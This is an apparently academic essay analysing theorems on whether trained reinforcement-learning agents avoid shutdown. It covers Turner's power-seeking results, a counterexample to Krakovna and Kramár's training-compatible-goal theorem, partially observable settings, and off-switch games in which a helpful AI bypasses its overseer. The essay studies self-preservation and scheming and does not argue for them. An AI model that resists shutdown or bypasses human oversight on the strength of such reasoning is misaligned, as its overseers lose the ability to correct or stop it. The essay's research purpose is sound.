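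In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly, without using a model of the environment to plan. The pseudonymous writer gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A question on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, asked for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms this is true of. It is true of algorithms that search for the actions with the highest reward, such as value iteration.

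Turner's argument undermines the 2021 theorem more than the 2022 one. If trained agents don't pursue reward, counting the reward functions that make a policy optimal reveals little about what they will do. For this reason, Turner called the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* "practically irrelevant to alignment" in a May 2023 note. He criticized its "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward does but defended the 2022 paper, which he said treated reward more realistically. When he announced that paper, he had described it as the one with a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

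The defence is right about the theorem itself, because the parameter $\theta$ only has to be something that goes into training, and the agent doesn't need to want reward or even represent it. But the theorem still requires permuted rewards to produce suitably permuted behaviour. For advanced agents, Turner and Tadepalli support this only with what they call speculation that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

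Even if an agent's behaviour depends on its reward, it may not avoid the ghost under most reward assignments. Suppose that an agent trained on the Pac-Man outcomes meets the ghost early and often, and learns to seek it out whenever being caught earns any positive reward. Otherwise it goes for the better fruit. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost and the two fruits, and the agent ends up with the ghost under four of them. The bandit learner that started with a high estimate for down had the same kind of bias.

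By March 2024 Turner no longer made an exception for the 2022 paper. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he wrote that he had misdirected "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote he listed both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

The essay's main argument against counting comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Nearly all the functions that fit a network's training data would do badly on new data, yet trained networks often do well on it. The share of possible functions that have some property is therefore a poor guide to whether training will find a function with that property.

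This is a strong objection to any argument that counts the possible results of one training run. The 2022 theorem counts reward settings instead, and $p(A\mid\theta)$ already includes any biases in the training process. Those biases could easily make the theorem's premise false, as they do for the agent that seeks out the ghost, but they don't refute the theorem itself. For a particular algorithm in a small environment, one could test the premise by training on every permutation of a reward function and counting where the agents end up.

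## Goals that fit the training data, 2023

The 2022 theorem varies the reward used in training. After training, that reward is fixed, but the goal the agent learned from it is still unknown. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind apply the same counting method to the goals the agent might have learned. They assume that its goal fits its behaviour in training, and ask what share of such goals would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

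### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramár represent a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state "has the highest expected reward".

Their example is CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour, and both belong to the set of goals that fit the training data. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

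Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer goals from behaviour, study nearly the same object and call it the "feasible reward set". Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it as the set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. They note that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, however much of it one observes.

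### The shutdown theorem

In the theorem's setting, the agent is in an unseen state, $s_{\text{new}}$. One action there leads to a terminal state, $s_{\text{term}}$, whose reward the agent collects once. Every other action keeps it running. In the robot's environment, by contrast, the robot collected the reward for Off at every later step.

Some of the states beyond $s_{\text{new}}$ are recurrent, which means that some policy returns to them again and again with certainty. For a recurrent state $s_{\text{rec}}$, take a policy that goes there from $s_{\text{new}}$ and keeps coming back. Its expected discounted visit count is

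$$V_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb 1(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

so a single visit on the very next step counts as 1. If the agent arrives at step $k$ and then stays for ever, the count is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 10 for a state one step away and 3.9 for a state ten steps away. At $\gamma=0.5$ the two counts are 2 and 0.004.

Proposition 2 shows that the count grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent visits a recurrent state infinitely often. The count therefore exceeds 1 for every recurrent state once $\gamma$ is high enough. For the state ten steps away, this happens at a $\gamma$ of about 0.82.

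Proposition 3 then reverses the agent's choice with one swap. Suppose that $V_{\text{rec}}>1$ and that shutdown is optimal in $s_{\text{new}}$.

1. Shutdown earns $\gamma\,r_{\text{term}}$, and the policy that keeps returning to $s_{\text{rec}}$ earns at least $\gamma\,V_{\text{rec}}\,r_{\text{rec}}$. It may earn more on the way, but not less, because no reward is negative.

2. Since shutdown is optimal, $r_{\text{term}}\ge V_{\text{rec}}\,r_{\text{rec}}>r_{\text{rec}}$.

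3. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown now earns only $\gamma\,r_{\text{rec}}$, while the returning policy earns at least $\gamma\,V_{\text{rec}}\,r_{\text{term}}$, which is more. Shutdown is no longer optimal.

Theorem 2 applies this argument to all the recurrent states with a visit count above 1. If there are $n$ of them, there are $n$ swaps, and the conclusion follows from Theorem 3.6 of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which has three conditions. Proposition 3 establishes one of them, the reversal. Another is that the swaps produce different reward functions, which holds because each swap moves the large terminal reward to a different recurrent state. The third is that the swapped reward function still belongs to the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramár argue that it does because the rewards of unseen states don't affect the rewards the agent received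 in training, so one can permute them freely.

They conclude that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which holds in each orbit if one leaves ties aside. With nine suitable recurrent states, that is nine goals in ten. They list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set.
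- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot get from $s_{\text{new}}$ to any state it visited in training.

It also matters that $s_{\text{term}}$ gives its reward only once, which is part of the setting and not on the list. If it gave its reward forever, as Off did, it would count as $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits from the next step. No recurrent state can have a higher count, so the swap argument would no longer give a strict inequality.

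### Four states where the theorem fails

The argument that the rewards of unseen states can be permuted freely has a gap. These rewards don't change what the agent earned in training, but they can change which action was best, because an action the agent didn't take may lead to unseen states. The following example, which is not in the paper, meets all the theorem's conditions but contradicts its conclusion.

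During training, the agent always stays in state $s_0$, though it could go to $s_{\text{new}}$. From $s_{\text{new}}$ it can shut down, or it can enter a state $s_{\text{loop}}$ and remain there forever. Once it leaves $s_0$, it cannot return. With $\gamma=0.9$, the visit count of $s_{\text{loop}}$ is 10, so $n=1$, and the theorem implies that at least as many goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown as lead it to accept shutdown.

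Read "highest expected reward" as the highest long-run return. Staying in $s_0$ earns $10\,r_0$. Leaving earns $r_0+0.9\,r_{\text{new}}+0.81\max(r_{\text{term}},\,10\,r_{\text{loop}})$. Staying is therefore optimal when

$$10\,r_0\;\ge\;r_{\text{new}}+0.9\max(r_{\text{term}},\,10\,r_{\text{loop}}),$$

and an agent in $s_{\text{new}}$ shuts down when $r_{\text{term}}>10\,r_{\text{loop}}$.

Now assign the rewards 2, 1, 0.05 and 0.001 to the four states in all 24 ways. If $s_0$ gets 0.05 or 0.001, leaving is always better. If it gets 2, staying is always better, which gives six assignments. If it gets 1, staying is better unless $s_{\text{loop}}$ has the 2, which gives four more. Ten assignments therefore fit the agent's behaviour in training, and six of them favour shutdown:

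| $s_0$ | $s_{\text{new}}$ | $s_{\text{term}}$ | $s_{\text{loop}}$ | Is staying still optimal after swapping $s_{\text{term}}$ and $s_{\text{loop}}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.001 | No |

The four successful swaps produce the other four goals in the set, all of which avoid shutdown. So six goals lead to shutdown and four avoid it, but according to the theorem at least half should avoid it.

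In the fifth row, the swap produces a goal that doesn't fit the training data. Before the swap, staying earns 10 and leaving to shut down earns about 2.6, so the agent stays. After the swap, the reward of 2 comes at every step in $s_{\text{loop}}$ instead of once at shutdown, so leaving earns about 17.2, and an agent with that goal would have left during training. The agent's staying is therefore evidence against goals that reward the loop highly, and much weaker evidence against goals that reward shutdown highly.

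More patience doesn't help, because for any $\gamma$ from 0.9 up to 1, the rewards $2$, $1$, $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1-\gamma)^2/10$ give the same count of six to four. At $\gamma=0.9$, the last two rewards are 0.05 and 0.001.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the related result that a fixed set of data may not determine whether a goal fits an expert's behaviour. In their example, the expert always takes the same action in the starting state, so the data contain no information about where the other action leads. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 in the starting state and in one of the two states beyond it. Under this function, the expert's behaviour is optimal if the untried action leads to the state with no reward, and falls short of optimal by 1 if that action leads to the state with a reward. Even infinitely many observations of the expert can't settle which is the case.

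### The missing assumption

The sixth assumption rules out a path from the new state back to the training states. The proof also requires that there be no path from a training state to an unseen one. Then every return available from a training state is a sum of rewards of training states. Swapping the rewards of $s_{\text{term}}$ and a recurrent state does not change these returns, so the swapped goal stays in the set and the rest of the proof holds.

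In the example, the repair amounts to locking the door out of $s_0$. All 24 assignments then fit the training behaviour, because the agent had no alternative. The agent avoids shutdown under fourteen of them and accepts it under ten, as the theorem predicts for $n=1$.

The theorem still holds if training leaves some reachable states unvisited, provided that the agent can't get from a training state to $s_{\text{term}}$ or to any of the $n$ recurrent states. CoinRun plausibly meets this condition, since the agent can't move the coin and so can't get from a training level to a test level. A system that had chances to disable a monitor or copy itself elsewhere during training, and took none of them, doesn't meet it. Its choice not to take them is evidence about its goal that the theorem doesn't take into account.

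The original argument still holds in the example if "highest expected reward" is read as the reward of the next state only. Staying then fits whenever $r_0$ exceeds $r_{\text{new}}$. Of the 12 assignments that remain, seven lead to avoiding shutdown and five to accepting it. Swapping $s_{\text{term}}$ with $s_{\text{loop}}$ changes neither of the rewards being compared.

This reading fits poorly with the rest of the paper, though. The introduction describes the agent's training behaviour as optimal for the goals in the set, and Proposition 3 uses long-run returns for the choice in $s_{\text{new}}$, so the agent would maximise immediate reward in training and long-run return afterwards. On this reading, the theorem also needs the assumption that none of the states whose rewards get swapped is one step from a training state. Without it, the theorem can fail. If a door also led from $s_0$ straight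 to $s_{\text{loop}}$, and the agent declined that too, staying would have the highest immediate reward in eight assignments. The agent would accept shutdown in five of these and avoid it in three.

The assumption of non-negative rewards allows zero rewards, which leaves a smaller gap. If $r_{\text{term}}$ and $r_{\text{rec}}$ are both zero, the strict inequality in the proof of Proposition 3 fails. When every reward is zero, the orbit has one member and every action is optimal, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of shutdown accepts it for the whole orbit. The problem also arises in the repaired example when one state has a reward of 1 and the other three have 0. Shutdown is best when $s_{\text{term}}$ has the 1, the loop is best when $s_{\text{loop}}$ has it, and the other two cases are ties. An agent that always breaks ties in favour of shutdown therefore accepts it in three of the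 four cases. Requiring strictly positive rewards fixes this, as does breaking ties at random among the optimal actions.

### Is the learned goal a random draw?

The repaired theorem still only counts goals. Krakovna and Kramár turn the count into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly from the set. Taken literally, this is impossible, because non-negative rewards have no upper limit and so no uniform distribution over them exists. But the conclusion only requires that goals in the same orbit be equally likely.

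The guarantee also weakens gradually when the goals aren't equally likely. Suppose that each goal that accepts shutdown is at most $k$ times as likely as each of its $n$ swapped versions. The same counting argument then gives a probability of at least $n/(n+k)$ for avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. With nine suitable recurrent states, training would have to favour the goals that accept shutdown nine to one before this guarantee dropped to one half. The theorem doesn't constrain the size of $k$. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, similarly concludes that the 2023 result still relies on an idealisation, with training-compatibility in place of optimality.

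*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a different argument, that AI systems will probably become schemers because so many goals would lead to scheming. The objection also applies directly to the 2023 theorem because, unlike the 2022 one, it counts the possible results of a single training run. In CoinRun, for example, the training-compatible set includes reward functions that favour the coin in training levels and an arbitrary spot in test levels. Such functions vastly outnumber the ones that favour the end of the level, so if training drew uniformly from the set, the agent's run to the end would be very surprising.

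The theorem doesn't predict which goal the agent learns. It requires only a rough balance between each goal and its swapped versions, which could hold even if training strongly prefers some goals to others. But CoinRun is a reason to doubt that balance. A goal such as reaching the end of the level assigns rewards to many states based on a feature they share. Swapping the rewards of two particular states breaks the pattern and produces a goal that no network is likely to learn.

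*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is more specific about which goals to expect. Krakovna and Kramár take their notion of a goal from this paper. In it, a policy has an internal goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to be likelier to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and the training algorithm to favour simple goals. Both tendencies make some goals likelier to be learned than permuted versions of them.

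The resulting bias could make power-seeking more or less likely. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the next few years of AI, also lists power and resources among the goals that training might instil directly. An agent with such goals would seek power regardless of the structure of the orbits. Conversely, training that often rewards an agent for stopping when told to could make $k$ large.

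Evidence from small networks suggests that the learned goal varies by chance, but that the way images encode colour strongly affects which goals are likely. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most of 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. The main cause of the split was that yellow consists of red and green light, and some agents had learned to detect the line through the red channel, others through the green. In a further run, one agent out of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining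 highly capable.

The definition of the training-compatible set also assumes that the trained agent's behaviour in training is exactly optimal for its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal that differs from the true one only in the few mazes, called distinguishing levels, where the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and does badly on the true one. So an agent can come out of training with a goal that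 its training behaviour doesn't quite optimise, and the set of goals to worry about is larger than the training-compatible set.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for that objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every other mix of the same levels. Applying this to shutdown would mean including the choice at $s_{\text{new}}$ among the training levels, with a reliable reward for the right answer, so the state would no longer be new. They say that they establish which failures are possible and don't model the learner's inductive bias, so their theorems don't give the missing probabilities either.

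Inverse reinforcement learning has made similar allowances for imperfect behaviour. Instead of a yes-or-no test, Lazzati and colleagues score each reward function by the gap between what the observed policy earns under it and the most that any policy could earn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators, none of them optimal, and still tries to recover a set of rewards rather than a single best guess. For the shutdown theorem, such a tolerance would enlarge the set of goals that fit the training data, but a swap could still move a goal across its boundary.

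*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a possible alternative to drawing uniformly from the goals that fit the training data. In this model, a motivation gains influence over an AI to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. Simplicity, speed, the number of goals of each type, and what the model absorbed from imitating human text act as a prior. The essay compares the result to Bayesian inference and recommends predicting from the posterior rather than from fit to training alone. The uniform draw corresponds to a flat prior combined with an all-or-nothing test of fit. The number of goals of each type still favours schemers, which behave well in training because that helps them gain influence later, but other considerations can outweigh it.

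The repaired theorem also does not cover schemers, because it assumes that deployment cannot be reached from the training states. A schemer behaves well in training because doing so leads to deployment. The four-state example can represent this case if the trained action in $s_0$ is to go to $s_{\text{new}}$ and training ends there. The goals that fit are then the other 14 assignments, of which ten avoid shutdown and four accept it. The link between training and the new state therefore favours avoiding shutdown here, whereas it favoured shutdown when the trained action was to stay.

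A follow-up to the essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that it is important to know which motivation an AI has, because schemers and agents that simply want reward can behave identically in training. It also concedes that the model leaves out what AI systems might come to want through their own reflection and deliberation, which could be the main source of their motivations. An agent's goal at the moment of the shutdown choice might then not be one that training selected.

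## Agents that see only part of their environment

The 2021 proofs assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. The standard model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, but instead of seeing the state, the agent receives an observation after each action. The probability of each observation depends on the action and the resulting state.

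### From hidden states to beliefs

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is its goal. The goal looks different from the other three cells, which all look the same. When the robot tries to move east or west, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves in the opposite direction. A wall at each end stops it.

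The robot can't know its cell, but it can keep a probability for each one. This list of probabilities is its belief state, $b$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)},$$

where $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $O$ the observation probabilities. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 1/3 in each ordinary cell, moves east and doesn't see the goal. It can be in cell 1 only if it slipped, which has probability 0.1/3 + 0.1/3 = 0.067. Cells 2 and 4 get 0.3 each. Dividing by the total gives beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

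In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent's belief is a probability distribution over the current state, given its past actions and observations. Remembering more details of the past would not improve this estimate, so the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP.

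The 2021 theorem doesn't cover the belief MDP, because that MDP has infinitely many states. Even in the corridor, every further move east without seeing the goal produces a new belief. Shuffling rewards freely among beliefs would also mostly produce functions that don't correspond to any assignment of rewards to the cells. The reward of a belief is the average $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$, so four numbers fix the reward of every belief in the corridor.

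*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* had dealt with a milder kind of incomplete information, in which the next state could depend on the last $k$ states instead of only the current one. Turner converted such environments into equivalent MDPs, which one can do by treating the last $k$ states as a single state. With five states and $k=3$, there are up to 125 combined states. The post still listed "finite and fully observable" among the assumptions left to relax.

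The conversion doesn't work for POMDPs in general, because the agent may need to remember something from arbitrarily long ago. Suppose a robot sees at the start which of two doors is safe, then waits in a blank corridor for a random time before choosing. No fixed number of recent observations is guaranteed to include the one it needs. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, by Kara and Yüksel, reviews results on approximating a POMDP with a finite window of history or a finite set of beliefs. Approximation alone does not establish an orbit majority, because a small error can change which side a nearly tied goal favours.

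### A robot that sees nothing

The 2022 theorem on outcome lotteries makes the belief MDP unnecessary in some POMDPs. Suppose that, in the version of the robot's environment with Countdown on the way to Off, Off and each of the two rooms has a lamp that is lit or dark with equal chances. This makes nine states, six of them final. The robot now receives the same observation whatever happens, so its policy is just a list of actions.

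If the robot goes to Off, its final belief is half "Off, lit" and half "Off, dark". With utilities $u$ on the final states, the value of this course is

$$\tfrac12\,u(\text{Off, lit})+\tfrac12\,u(\text{Off, dark}).$$

Expected utility is linear in the belief, so a final belief is a lottery over outcomes. Theorem A.13 therefore applies, since it covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries.

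The robot can choose from three lotteries, one each for Off, Red and Blue. Exchanging the two Off states with the two Red states, matching lit with lit and dark with dark, swaps the Off and Red lotteries and leaves Blue's unchanged. Exchanging the Off states with the Blue states likewise swaps their lotteries and leaves Red's unchanged. The survival options therefore contain two copies of the shutdown lottery, so at least twice as many permuted utility functions favour the Hall as favour Countdown. Because the permutations act on the hidden states, every permuted function is still a goal about the world.

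The majority is weaker if the rewards of Countdown and the Hall also count, as they do with discounting. A swap must then exchange these two states as well, which turns the course through the Hall to Blue into a nonexistent course through Countdown to Blue. This changes the list of options, so Theorem A.13 no longer applies. The 2021 pairing argument still gives an optimal robot an ordinary majority for the Hall, but the two-to-one majority can disappear, and the two sides are almost equal for $\gamma$ close to 0.

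### Any finite number of steps

The same reasoning works for agents that see only part of their environment, provided that they act for a fixed number of steps. A policy can use everything the agent has observed so far. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, the agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. With ten steps it has 2¹⁰²³, still a finite number.

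Once the environment and the starting belief are fixed, each policy determines a lottery over outcomes, and the policy's value is that lottery's expected utility. The agent chooses from a finite set $C$ of these lotteries, as a fully informed agent does. Partial observation only affects which lotteries are in $C$. Theorem A.13 still applies whenever one side contains $n$ copies of the other and the permutations leave $C$ unchanged.

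An outcome can be a final state, a whole sequence of states, or a whole sequence of observations, and the choice can greatly change the size of the majority. Suppose an agent watches a screen of four pixels and flips one pixel at each of three steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, the screen freezes permanently. Freezing the screen at the start gives one possible sequence of screens, and staying active gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so goals about the whole sequence favour staying active by at least 48 to 1. If the goals instead concern only the last screen, which also shows whether it froze, the agent can reach eight final screens by staying active and one by freezing, so the guarantee falls to 8 to 1.

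### How observations break the symmetry

What an agent sees can differ from one part of the environment to another. Suppose the earlier robot with the lamps now presses one of two switches just before the end, and a coin toss that it can't see determines which switch lights the lamp. A blind robot still lights the lamp half the time, so its three lotteries haven't changed.

Suppose a sign on the way to Off reveals the right switch. The robot can then choose with certainty whether the lamp is lit or dark when it shuts down. If it goes to the rooms instead, the lamp's state still depends on chance. Permuting outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a random one, so the outcome distributions the robot can reach by surviving no longer contain a permuted copy of those it can reach by shutting down.

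Take a utility of 1 for three of the six final states and 0 for the other three. There are 20 ways to do this, and an optimal robot's choices depend on where the sign stands:

| Position of the sign | Favour survival | Favour shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| On the way to Off | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| On the way to the rooms | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 16 |

A sign adds options on the side where it stands, so information here works as a form of power. One sign can turn a two-to-one majority for survival into a three-to-one majority for shutdown. Counting final states would not show this, because the robot can end up in the same six states in every row.

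### Infinite horizons and undecidability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli note that Theorem 3.6 does not assume a finite environment, but that they "currently do not see how to apply" it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. One obstacle is that an orbit can then contain infinitely many reward functions for each side, so "at least $n$ times as many" no longer distinguishes the two sides.

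An infinite horizon with finitely many hidden states is easier, though the following argument is not in their paper. The agent has infinitely many policies, but each still has a visit distribution over the $d$ hidden states, and a reward function has at most $d!$ permuted versions. With discounting, some policy always attains the highest value. The counting argument for an optimal agent therefore still holds if the permutations satisfy the conditions of Theorem A.13 on the infinite set of visit distributions.

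A symmetry of the environment is enough to check those conditions without listing the visit distributions. Suppose Start leads to three wings with identical hidden machinery, and the designers consider one safe. Swapping the safe wing with either of the others leaves the environment's structure unchanged, so at least twice as many goals favour the other two wings as favour the safe one. This holds even if nobody can work out the best policy inside a wing.

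*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. The result holds for discounted, undiscounted and average reward, and for the goal of avoiding certain states. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), answered a question that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

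The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which have finitely many states and read a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves the automaton between states with fixed probabilities. It is undecidable whether some word gives the automaton more than a given chance of ending in an accepting state. A blind agent faces the same problem, with its actions as the letters and its plan as the word.

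Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proves that emptiness is undecidable even for a single machine with seven states when only the starting distribution varies. The problem is still undecidable with six states if each state has an output value between 0 and 1 and the question is whether some word makes the expected output exceed a threshold. In that version, the starting distribution and the five letters are fixed, and only the output values vary.

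The six-state machine can be turned into an environment for a blind agent, with the output values as the rewards. The agent has one action for each of the five letters and a sixth called "stop". If it stops at the start, it goes to Off and gets a utility of 1/2. If it stops later, it goes to one of six terminal states and gets the output value of the machine's current state. If it never stops, it gets nothing. Immediate shutdown is then optimal exactly when no word has an expected output above 1/2. By Rote's result, no algorithm can decide, for every choice of the six output values, whether the agent should shut down immediately, even though the environment has only 14 states.

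This rules out a general program that takes any infinite-horizon POMDP and any orbit and returns the exact count of goals that favour shutdown. It doesn't rule out answers for particular environments or proofs by symmetry, such as the one for the three wings. It also doesn't apply to finite horizons, where a program can in principle try every policy. However, *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* describes exact finite-horizon algorithms as computationally intractable for even modest problems.

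Discounting also helps because it limits how much later rewards matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step $T$ add at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than 0.0003 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=100$. A program can therefore approximate the value of each side to any accuracy, and will eventually find the better one unless they tie exactly. The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability results to approximation in general, while the 2003 abstract does so only for undiscounted objectives.

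### An AI that knows more than its overseer

Even an AI with exactly the right goal can have a reason to avoid shutdown, if it knows something that its overseer doesn't.

The starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot has the same goal as a human but may be unsure what that goal is. It can act immediately and bypass her oversight, switch itself off, or wait for her to either let it act or switch it off. If she is rational and knows her own preferences, the robot loses nothing by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure what she wants.

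Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code for the job is written for the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

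| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the human responds as before. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so a perfectly helpful AI with a perfectly rational overseer sometimes bypasses the off switch.

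The example shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. There are 24 ways to place the same four payoffs in the table. In the eight that put 3 and 5 in opposite corners, every optimal pair of policies has the AI bypass the switch at least some of the time. In the other 16, some optimal pair never does. The incentive here comes from how the knowledge is divided, and it does not depend on most goals producing it.

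Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, the AI can always wait without loss. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to wait. Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the AI still waited every time, the payoff would be 7/6.

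When the AI waits, a human who knows its policy can infer something about what it saw. If she has better information, the most useful message for the AI to send can change. Waiting is always optimal if the AI can tell her everything it saw, but Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. Their model has a single round and a shared payoff, and it assumes that the human is rational, that she can be consulted without lowering the payoff, and that both players know the rules.

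Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, looks for agents that accept shutdown under partial observation. He uses a 2015 definition of corrigibility, under which an agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents shutdown nor seeks it, builds successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its task. He shows that no single reward function makes the agent that maximises it corrigible in all partially observable Markov decision processes where shutdown gives zero reward forever, some action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states give positive reward. The result assumes that the agent values tampered reward as highly as real reward, and Turner doubted that most trained networks do.

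Nayebi's alternative is a weighted sum of five utilities, with deference weighted most heavily and the task least. In one round, the deference term gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, so the best policy always waits. In the file-deletion game, always waiting would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the AI could not communicate. Nayebi's game allows messages. If the AI truthfully reports the type of code, the human can decide with full knowledge and the payoff rises to 2.

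He also extends the guarantee to many rounds, with a bound on the probability of any violation. The conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Write $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5$ for the five weights. One condition requires a safety margin that is at most $\alpha_4$ to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a total that includes the four largest weights. That total is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition implies

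$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma<\tfrac19.$$

At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts less than one three-billionth as much as an immediate one. The guarantee therefore does not cover the patient agents described in the 2021 and 2023 shutdown theorems.

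## Random goals in decision trees, 2025

Many of the results so far depend on the discount rate, from the robot's choice between Off and the Red room to the narrow range of Nayebi's guarantee. Tarsney's framework has no discount rate. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and its environment can be any finite sequence of choices and chance events. Tarsney argues that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments to support Bostrom's claim, which concerned a wide range of both. This objection fits the 2016 and 2021 models better than the 2022 theorem on outcome lotteries, which Tarsney's framework closely resembles.

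### Decision trees and random agents

A decision tree branches from a single starting point. The agent chooses the branch at some points, while at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome, and Tarsney assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its choice points, and it may randomise. Every strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, so an agent at the start of a tree $X$ in effect chooses from a set of lotteries, $\mathcal L(X)$.

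With three outcomes, one can draw this set inside a triangle of all possible lotteries, where each corner stands for certainty of one outcome. A robot that must choose between the Red and Blue rooms can reach the whole edge between those corners, because it can randomize between the rooms in any proportion. A robot that is bound to end up in Off can reach only the Off corner.

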